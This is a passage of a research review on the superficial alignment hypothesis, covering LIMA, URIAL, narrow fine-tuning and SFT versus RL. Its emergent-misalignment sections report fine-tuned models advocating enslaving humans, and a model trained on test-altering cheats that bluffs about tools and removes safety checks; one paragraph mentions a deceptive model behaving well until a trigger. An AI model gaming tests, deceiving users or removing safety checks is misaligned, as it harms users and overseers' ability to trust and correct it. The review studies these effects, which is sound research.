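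LIMA's behaviour fits this account fairly well. Zhou and colleagues graded its answers to 20 requests unlike anything in its training data, and judged nine excellent, seven acceptable and four failures. With so few requests, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. One request was for a stand-up routine mocking a power company in the style of the comedian George Carlin, which LIMA wrote. When asked to order a pizza, it offered a link to the restaurant's website and said it couldn't place the order itself, but the link was just the word "Link" in brackets. Neither reply could be a stored answer, though the pizza reply looks more helpful than it is.

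Two small additions to the training data had large effects. LIMA had been trained only on single exchanges, and in ten test conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and tuned the model again, one of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another trial, they added six examples of answers with a prescribed structure. LIMA then wrote a marketing plan under the headings a user had specified, although the data contained no marketing plans. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so LLaMA had probably learned most of it during pretraining.

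### Comparing the two models token by token

If tuning changes only style, a tuned model and its base model should differ mainly in their choice of stylistic words. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* tests this. The tuned model first writes a complete answer, always taking its most probable next token. Then, at each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the request and everything the tuned model had written up to that point, and check how highly the base model ranks the tuned model's next token.

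They did this for 1,000 requests with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had tuned with demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The token that the tuned model used was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The larger disagreements were mostly over apologies, refusals and words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and they were most common near the start of an answer. The results were similar for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were tuned only on demonstrations.

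This is good evidence that the base model had most of the facts. In one example, the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", and the base model ranked the right tokens first once it had read the opening "Thank you for asking! The". But the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written, so the 77.7% is not the share of the answer it would have produced unaided. Much of any text, such as the second half of a long word, is also easy to predict. The figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two unrelated models agree.

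Counting every token equally also hides the ones that matter most. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 would fall outside the base model's top three. The tuning was superficial if those tokens all belong to polite phrases, but if one is a minus sign in a calculation, tuning has changed the answer, even though the two models' predictions match almost everywhere else.

### A prompt that replaces tuning

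The same researchers then tried to get a tuned model's behaviour from a base model by prompting alone. Their prompt, called URIAL, has a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, then three example requests with carefully styled answers. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, gives details in a list where appropriate, and ends with a short summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request.

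GPT-4 rated most of the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated a separate set for safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Request in a plain template | With URIAL | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

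For the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than tuning. This suggests a better prompt might have narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and the SFT model in OpenAI's comparison, although that comparison used different models and judges.

These ratings seem to depend a good deal on presentation. GPT-4 scored only 4.8 on the same scale, hardly more than a prompted Llama-2-70b, although the researchers found open models clearly weaker in mathematics, coding and science. Llama-2-7b's factuality score rose from 3.56 with plain examples in the prompt to 4.16 with URIAL, though its weights were unchanged. The styled examples may have elicited more accurate answers, or may have made the answers look more accurate to the judge. The researchers say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

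Tuning can also make a model worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7b with URIAL correctly answered yes, while the tuned version answered no. A single example proves little, but GPT-3's score on DROP similarly fell after supervised fine-tuning.

### How many kilobytes a task takes

Examples, prompts and changed weights are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by asking how much information someone has to add to a base model before it reaches a given score. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

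C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program can use the base model and standard Python libraries, and only what it adds to them counts towards its length. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, once a base model is available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

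No one can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers build many programs. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples that the program tunes the model on before answering, and some contain new weights to add to the model. The researchers run each program on the task's test questions, record its length and score, and keep those that no other program beats on both. These programs form a curve showing the best score found for each length.

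The programs store text in compressed form, using the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts with high probability takes up little space. The base model's loss on "red, green" in the invented colours example from the first section was 7.82, or about 11.3 bits, compared with 80 bits for the same ten characters as plain text. When a program contains training data, the model unpacks one batch, trains on it, and then uses its improved predictions to unpack the next. The compressed size of each batch is therefore the model's loss on it just before training on it, as in the first part of the measure that Donoway and colleagues proposed.

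Some of the resulting programs are tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and most of those bytes were the Python script itself. Another program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.63 to 34.43. A program that small can't hold the answers to more than a handful of problems, so answers stored in it can't explain the improvement.

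For instruction following, the models reached their best IFEval scores only with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes, thousands of times larger than the mathematics program. One reason may be that IFEval has many types of constraint, each with its own meaning. In a related experiment, Olmo3-7B scored 68.5% at best, and a copy with random weights instead of pretrained ones still reached 26.6%, presumably by meeting some constraints by accident.

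The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to store all three billion of its weights again. But these program lengths are only upper bounds, and this one may be very loose, since the compressed training set takes up about four megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B after the developers' full tuning. Making the added program longer than about a kilobyte then hardly changed the score, because the tuning had already done most of what the longer programs did. The researchers take this as a precise version of the idea that tuning brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. However, the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval.

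The measure is relevant to the claim about how much tuning teaches, but it is little help in judging whether tuning teaches only style, since half a kilobyte could encode either a tone of voice or a useful rule for solving problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. By their measure, superficiality is a matter of degree and depends on the model, the task and the target score.

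### When better-looking answers aren't better

The main complaint about LIMA in the LessWrong post was that Zhou and colleagues relied on people's preferences to evaluate it and published no standard benchmark results. Another was that they had written most of the test requests. They had also given 30 requests about sensitive or harmful subjects to LIMA but to no other model, so there was no comparison for its 80% rate of safe answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the team members who wrote the training requests had significant contact with those who wrote the test requests.

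Some commenters thought the post was too harsh. One preferred human judgement to most benchmarks, which can be badly designed or leak into training data, and thought that competing with GPT-4 at all was impressive. Another said that tests of knowledge such as MMLU were irrelevant because this kind of tuning rarely improves scores on them. If so, that is a reason to take the superficial alignment hypothesis seriously.

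The post also argued that a small set of good answers can't make a model safe, because the answers could equally have come from a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger appears. A commenter replied that the hypothesis doesn't imply that bad answers will be eliminated. Who is right depends on what "sufficiently" means in LIMA's corollary, and the paper doesn't define it. An 80% rate of safe answers might be sufficient for a research demonstration but not for a public product.

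In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much human preference ratings can hide about a model's abilities. They tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. This measure favors the imitation model in the same way that LIMA's measure favors LIMA, but the researchers were still surprised by how good the answers looked.

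But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, no matter how much of this data they trained on. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model explain how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both begin with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

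Critics of LIMA can cite this study against its evaluation method, but the results support much of LIMA's hypothesis. Tuning on a large amount of broad data changed the style of the answers but left factual ability about where it was after pretraining. Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

Narrow training was the exception. When Gudibande and colleagues tuned LLaMA on 6,000 machine-written questions and answers resembling those in one factual benchmark, its score on that benchmark rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Tuning on a much larger general collection had not produced such a gain. Format is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the test prompts already included three worked examples, but it could still come from better recall of facts in LLaMA's pretraining data.

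### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how far examples close to the task can take a model. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 15,000 examples for a single task, then scored each model on a matching benchmark. The scores roughly followed a power law,

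P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If b is large, the curve is nearly flat. The table uses their constants for Llama-3-8B to calculate the score at three sizes of dataset.

| Task | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% (7,500) | 35% |
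| Instruction following, with data full of constraints | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% (5,000) | 21% |
| Instruction following, with general data | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% (15,000) | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% (10,000) | 10% |

The model was still improving after thousands of examples. If it had only needed to learn the style of a mathematical answer, it should have stopped improving after a few hundred. Further gains do require far more data, though. Doubling the score takes about 200 times as much data when b is 7.66, and over two million times as much when b is 21.12.

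The formula gives a score of zero when there are no examples, which is wrong for most base models, and it eventually exceeds 100%. The researchers fitted each curve to only a few dataset sizes, so other slowly rising curves might fit as well. For 1,000 examples of multi-step reasoning questions, the formula gives about 28%, but the model scored 36% on a test of 100 questions. The steady improvement is better established than the exact formula. It also appeared on GSM1k, a private set of new mathematics problems, so the models had not simply seen the test questions in pretraining.

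To separate style from reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o label the kinds of mistake in each wrong answer. Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. The paper also reports that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, but that correlation seems to rest on four versions of one model, so the different rates of improvement are stronger evidence.

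They also repeated the LIMA experiment on Llama-3-8B, training one copy on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24%. On the questions with several steps, it preferred the mathematics copy, so style doesn't always determine its choice. But because this method can favour a model that solves a third as many problems, it can't establish that 1,000 general examples are enough for mathematics.

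The same paper offers some evidence of transfer. The researchers first taught a copy of Llama-3-8B to answer questions in several steps, using only old facts. They then tuned this copy and the base model on 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Each event came with a direct question, which was part of the training, and a second question that required combining the event with another fact. For example, after learning which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023, a model had to name that artist's father.

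| Model | Direct questions | Questions combining two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 37% |
| Model first taught to reason in steps | 81% | 55% |

The direct questions test memorisation, since the models had trained on them. The other questions were new, and the earlier practice with unrelated facts helped on those too. With only 100 questions, the size of the gain is uncertain. The model had also learned to recall the relevant event before answering. This habit is partly a matter of format, but it can change which answer the model reaches.

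All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data of this kind, so the company benefits from a finding that more examples keep improving a model. The datasets and base models are public, though, so anyone can repeat the experiments. The findings also fit some results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who found that reaching the best scores can take megabytes of added information.

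The two papers disagree mostly because they define the hypothesis differently. Raghavendra and colleagues take it to predict that a few examples bring a model to its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues require only a high score, and accept that the last few points may take far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes and hardly improved with longer ones. Whether this result counts for or against the hypothesis depends on how high a score one expects.

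### Which claim survives, and for which tasks

The claim that little data suffices holds up best for conversation. A few dozen dialogues made LIMA much better at conversation, a hundred examples fixed most format errors, and a prompt of about 1,000 tokens could make a strong base model respond in the style of a tuned one. The claim also holds for tasks a base model can nearly do already, such as translating into French. It fails for mathematics and multi-step questions in smaller models, where errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Following explicit constraints falls in between, since a few hundred examples worked well and adding more helped slowly.

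The claim that tuning teaches only style is too strong, because reasoning errors kept falling long after the answer format had stabilized. The weaker claim that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and tuning helps the model use it more reliably is still plausible. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their models without worked examples in the prompt, so some of the gain may have come from abilities the base models already had.

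In contractors' data, the skills the examples cover seem to matter more than the number of examples. LIMA's thousand general examples worked well for conversation but poorly for mathematics. A thousand worked problems helped much more with mathematics, but a judge of chatbots rated the resulting answers poorly.

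## Broad changes from narrow training data

LIMA used few examples, but each paired a request with an answer, and together they covered many kinds of request. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on answers without requests in one experiment and on a narrow range of requests and answers in another, and the models still began to follow instructions in general. In a third experiment, they got a similar effect with three hand-written rules and no training. Memorized answers can't explain these results, but it is also hard to see how the demonstrations could have taught a skill when they contained so little of it. Narrow training can also have unwanted broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models tuned to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

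### Training on answers alone

In each experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tuned one copy of a base model on the 1,030 examples in the LIMA dataset in the ordinary way, altered another copy by a cruder method, and had a language model judge which copy gave the better answers. The judging system, AlpacaEval, corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. A win rate of 50% would mean that the cruder method worked as well as ordinary instruction tuning. The team used two base models with seven billion parameters each.

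| Change to the base model | Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 1,030 LIMA answers | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics only | 1,000 problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code only | 374 short programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
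| Chess only | 1,000 games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | None | 24.4% | Not tested |

For the models in the second row, the researchers deleted every request and left an empty space in the template where it belonged. The loss for one answer was then

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the ordinary loss without the request x. Training of this kind raises the probability of good answers in general, but it gives the model no information about which answer goes with which request. The resulting models still won about 43% of their comparisons.

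They could do so because the base models already tended to give the matching answer a higher probability than a good answer to some other request. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives a suitable recipe a probability of one in a million, a helpful answer about tax one in a billion, and another cookery question one in a hundred. If training makes everything that looks like a helpful answer 100,000 times more likely, the recipe rises to one in ten and overtakes the cookery question, while the tax answer only reaches one in 10,000. These invented numbers illustrate how a model can start giving the right answer even though its training never linked an answer to a request.

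The researchers checked two less interesting explanations. The template labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant, which might have given the model a cue about what to do. With the labels changed to A and B, the win rate for Llama-2-7B fell only slightly, to 41.8%. Some LIMA answers also begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the missing requests to the model. GPT-4 found 99 such answers and rewrote them to remove the restatement. With these changes, OLMo-7B won 43.3% of the time, almost the same as before, though results varied more between training runs.

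### Poems, recipes and chess

In the second experiment, each model was trained on both requests and answers, but all from one narrow task. The poetry data, for example, consisted of requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by a well-known poem. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on this data still answered in prose rather than verse, saying that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers.

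The training affected the format of unrelated answers. The recipe model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and continued with a somewhat coherent list. The mathematics model often ended its answers on any subject with four hash signs and a number, as the training problems did, but it followed their full style only when the request resembled them. An ordinary answer with a stray number at the end is good evidence that the model did more than learn a single format and apply it everywhere.

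In these experiments, chess was the only one of the five tasks where narrow data produced the failure that sceptics expect. The chess-tuned models answered almost every request with a list of moves, and for Llama-2-7B the win rate was no better than the base model's. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so many games open with one of a few moves, which would make the first tokens of an answer very predictable.

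The win rates are also weak evidence of accuracy. One answer from the mathematics model was that Georgia took its name from the King of Georgia. An inaccurate answer like this still has the right subject and form, so it can easily beat a base model's rambling.

### The three rules

The rules adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. At each step, every possible token w gets a score r(w), and its new probability is

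p(w) = p_base(w) × exp(r(w)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of 0 leaves a token's weight alone, a score of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 148.

The first rule makes the model stop by giving the marker that ends an answer a score of 15n/250 after n tokens. The marker's weight is therefore about 20 times its normal value after 50 tokens and 400 times after 100. Removing this rule cut the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any of the three rules.

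The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every step. It lowers the scores of angle brackets, to keep the model from copying parts of the template, and of words such as "I" and "should", which base models tended to use in mistaken refusals. It slightly raises the scores of line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that begin lists and headings. If a base model gives "I" a 30% chance of being the first word of an answer and "The" a 5% chance, lowering the score of "I" by 5 makes "The" about 25 times as likely as "I", and the model begins a different kind of text. The win rate without this rule was 16.3%.

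The third rule discourages repetition by giving every token the model has already used a score of −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5. Without this rule, the win rate was 14.3%. In the published code, the penalty also covers words from the request. Otherwise, the rules are the same for every request.

The results were uneven. The paper prints three answers that were not hand-picked, and only one, an explanation of kickball, is really good. When asked about the states' names, the adjusted model described the size and population of the United States. But without the rules, the same base model won only 2.4% of the time, and the rules contain no facts, examples or task descriptions.

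### What is left for the demonstrations to teach

Stored answers can't explain the new behaviour in any of the three experiments. The first group of models had no requests to pair with their answers, the poetry model had no stored answer about the states, and the rules stored no answers. The experiments show that a model can respond sensibly to new requests without relying on stored answers, though they don't prove that a model tuned on contractors' data stores none.

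The same results also weaken the claim that the demonstrations teach the skill. If a model follows instructions after training on poems, the fact that it also does so after training on varied requests is weak evidence that the variety taught it to. Most of the ability must have come from the base model, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Some of it may have come from instruction data mixed into pretraining. The researchers couldn't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, but they got similar results with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any such data.

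Ordinary tuning still won every comparison. Its lead over training on answers alone was modest, but it beat the poetry model and the rules about three times out of four. The comparison model was also fairly weak, with only seven billion parameters and about a thousand training examples. AlpacaEval mostly tests whether an answer is helpful, so it doesn't show whether a model tuned on poems could keep to the unusual constraints in IFBench, where even well-tuned models struggled. I think the experiments show that a model needs to learn little from demonstrations about answering in general, but they leave open how much it learns from them about following difficult instructions exactly.

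### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Hewitt and colleagues warned developers who tune a model for one task to test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because its behaviour on other tasks may change too. The insecure-code experiment gave a more serious reason for such testing.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability. The tuned models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that the models sometimes advocated enslaving humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

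*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in controls where the requests presented the insecure code as educational, or where the code was secure. If the vulnerable code alone had caused the effect, the educational version should have caused it too. But writing vulnerable code for a lesson is helpful, while slipping it into a program that someone expects to work is harmful. So although a model can learn to respond to instructions from answers alone, what it learns from an answer can depend on the request.

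Vetter and colleagues measured the effect in four open models. They tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice and, separately, on harmless advice in the same field. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, 30 times each. The table shows the share of answers that a judge rated both misaligned and reasonably coherent.

| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Harmless advice, highest of the three fields |
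|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240, so the difference between harmful and harmless advice can't be due to chance. The effect is broad, but even the worst model gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time, and the researchers had chosen the questions because they might bring out such answers.

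### Why bad answers spread

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Training it on harmful answers can reduce the loss by making such a character more prominent, which raises the probability of all the harmful answers at once. The character also has views on human beings and ways to make quick money, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. This is close to Gwern's idea that fine-tuning makes a different hypothesis about the text the most probable, except that here it is the wrong one. It would also explain the educational control, since an ordinary helpful assistant would write insecure code for a lesson, and training on that code would not need to make an unpleasant character more prominent.

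To test the idea, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. In ordinary text, the most influential one responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 3. Strengthening it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of their harmful training sets had. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they tried this.

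Wang and colleagues also tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the tuning just undid the model's safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the base model's internal representation, before any harmful training. The tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern like this.

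The format of the data mattered too. The same content caused much less misalignment as code than as advice, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. In another test, the researchers identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. If all misaligned models shared a single villainous persona, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

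The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer. Their automatic judge also agreed only moderately with human ratings. Still, the pattern matches what Hewitt and colleagues saw in the mathematics model, whose borrowed style was strongest on requests resembling its training problems. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since training could amplify some unpleasant character while how much of it appears depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. I think the newer evidence rules out a uniform switch from a good model to an evil one.

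### Broad transfer and intended transfer

Transfer is broad when training changes a model's answers to requests very different from the demonstrations. It is intended when the people who prepared the data wanted that change. Broad transfer happened to be useful in the poetry model and was harmful in the insecure-code model. Nobody could have predicted either result from a description of the task in the training data.

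A sceptic can therefore underestimate how broadly contractors' answers change a model's behaviour and still be right to worry about what the model learned. Suppose contractors write short answers because the company wants its chatbot to be concise. The model could learn to leave out unnecessary detail, or it could learn that explanations are unwelcome. Both lessons fit the demonstrations and carry over to new subjects, and a user would see the difference only on a question that needs a long answer. A test on new requests therefore has to include some for which the intended lesson and the likely alternatives lead to different answers.

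InstructGPT's hedging when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin may be a mild example of a model learning something its trainers didn't intend, though the hedging probably came from the reward model rather than the demonstrations.

A general test can also miss something a model learned unintentionally. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But on more specific tests, it was more likely than a model trained on honest answers to bluff on questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

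Unintended transfer may be easy to reverse, though the evidence is mixed. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1% on the main test, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. That study used different data, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason to check whether a model has merely learned how long its answers should be.

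### Answers that people wrote

None of this work used ordinary contractor data. The answers in the first group of experiments came mostly from forums, websites and public datasets, and the insecure code came from a language model that researchers set up to produce flawed work. Contractors make mistakes, but companies do not normally pay them to harm users. The share of bad answers also matters. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, mild misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were subtly wrong.

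Flawed answers written by people may not have the same effect. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from real programs and on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The model gave malicious answers only when it had also become somewhat incoherent, and good human data had nearly the same effect as flawed data. The feature linked to unpleasant characters was also not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different phenomenon.

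Vetter and colleagues reached a similar result with web pages about villains and domination. Tuning on cleaned-up versions of the pages raised misalignment to 4.6% at most, and a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. Tuning on new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.4%, with far less incoherence. But a web page is a poor substitute for a contractor's answer, because nobody wrote it in reply to a request. The difference between the two results could come from the question-and-answer form or from the way models write.

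Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) used human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, which are closer to a contractor's work. They built one training set from the answers with the most votes and another from the answers with the fewest votes to the same questions. Both caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. The quality of the answers can explain only that difference, so the rest of the misalignment must have another cause, such as the loss of earlier safety training.

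So the insecure-code result is a poor guide to what a typical contractor dataset will do. But like the experiments with poems, it shows that supervised fine-tuning can change how a model answers requests that the training examples didn't cover, and developers use the same kind of training on contractors' data. To find out how much of the useful change comes from pairing requests with answers, a developer could train one copy of the base model on the contractors' requests and answers, and another on the answers alone. If both copies did equally well on new requests, the model would have learned very little from the pairing.

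## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

The experiments with poems and insecure code don't show whether another training method would generalise better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. SFT made the model much worse at following a rule changed after training, while RL made it somewhat better. The paper's title became a common summary of the two methods, but later experiments traced much of SFT's failure to the demonstrations used for training. SFT can match RL on similar tasks when the demonstrations include varied prompts, worked reasoning and enough solutions to learn from. Contractors' answers may lack these features.

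### Two tasks and a changed rule

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24, using each number exactly once. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule.

In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real streets. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly right". Both tasks have a text-only version and a version with pictures.

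Chu and colleagues first tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations of each task. They then gave one copy more SFT on expert answers and another copy RL, using the same amount of computing for each. In the card game, the RL copy earned 5 points for a correct formula and lost 1 to 3 points for various errors. A program flagged its wrong answers, and it could try again, up to five times per hand. The table shows the scores under the changed rule.

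| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of single steps that were correct. The losses from SFT are much more striking than the gains from RL. After RL, the model still failed on 85% of the text hands. A navigator that gets 45% of its steps right would complete a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts. In the picture version, neither the SFT model nor the RL model completed more than 1% of whole routes with the new commands.

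The 1.3% may also overstate the collapse. An episode ends once the model has used up its two attempts at a step, and the sample routes in the paper begin with a turn. A model that got only its turns wrong may therefore never have reached the many forward steps it should have got right, since the command to move forward is the same under both rules.

Changing the pictures instead of the rule gave a similar result. After training on black cards, the model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with more SFT. After training on routes in New York, its score on a benchmark of routes in nine cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. That benchmark has only 18 routes, and these percentages match 3, 14 and 2 routes, so the RL gain is large but the SFT loss seems to be a single route.

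### What it means to memorise a rule

Suppose the hand is a queen, a 6 and two 3s. (This is an invented example.) If the queen counts as 10, one solution is

(10 − 6) × (3 + 3) = 4 × 6 = 24

If the queen counts as 12, the same formula gives (12 − 6) × (3 + 3) = 36, so the model needs a different one, such as 12 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 24.

A model that has memorised "a queen is 10" will write the first formula unchanged. The arithmetic is correct, but the hand no longer contains a 10. A model that reads the new value but puts it into the memorised formula will get 36. To succeed, a model has to read the rule and look for a new formula.

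Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but changing a rule doesn't test for copies. A model could be very good at finding formulas and still fail this test because it counts every queen as 10, so failing doesn't mean that it has stored whole answers.

However, a model could do well under the training rule by memorising one formula for each solvable set of four numbers. Each card has one of ten values under that rule, so there are at most 715 different sets (the number of ways to choose four from ten with repeats). Lin and colleagues, who reused the data, report that the full training set has 800,000 demonstrations. A high score under the training rule therefore can't show that SFT taught the model to search for formulas.

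In the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the new rule, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the output format counts them as 10. This may be a mistake in the printed example only. If the tests used the same wording, a model that counted a queen as 10 was following part of its instructions.

### Why reinforcement learning still needed demonstrations

When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the base model without any SFT, every run on the text version of the card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies, and the program could not extract an answer from them, so the rewards gave the model nothing to learn from. A round of SFT made the output format stable enough for RL to work. The model was again learning format, as in the 2023 experiments with permitted labels, but here it had to learn the format before it could learn anything else.

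The arithmetic of RL makes the problem clearer. In GRPO, the RL method in several of the later studies, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, two right attempts out of eight score about +1.73 each, and the six wrong ones score about −0.58 each. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Demonstrations avoid this because they supply a right answer even when the model would never have found one.

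RL could not restore a navigation model's performance on the new commands after too much SFT had reduced it to below 1%.

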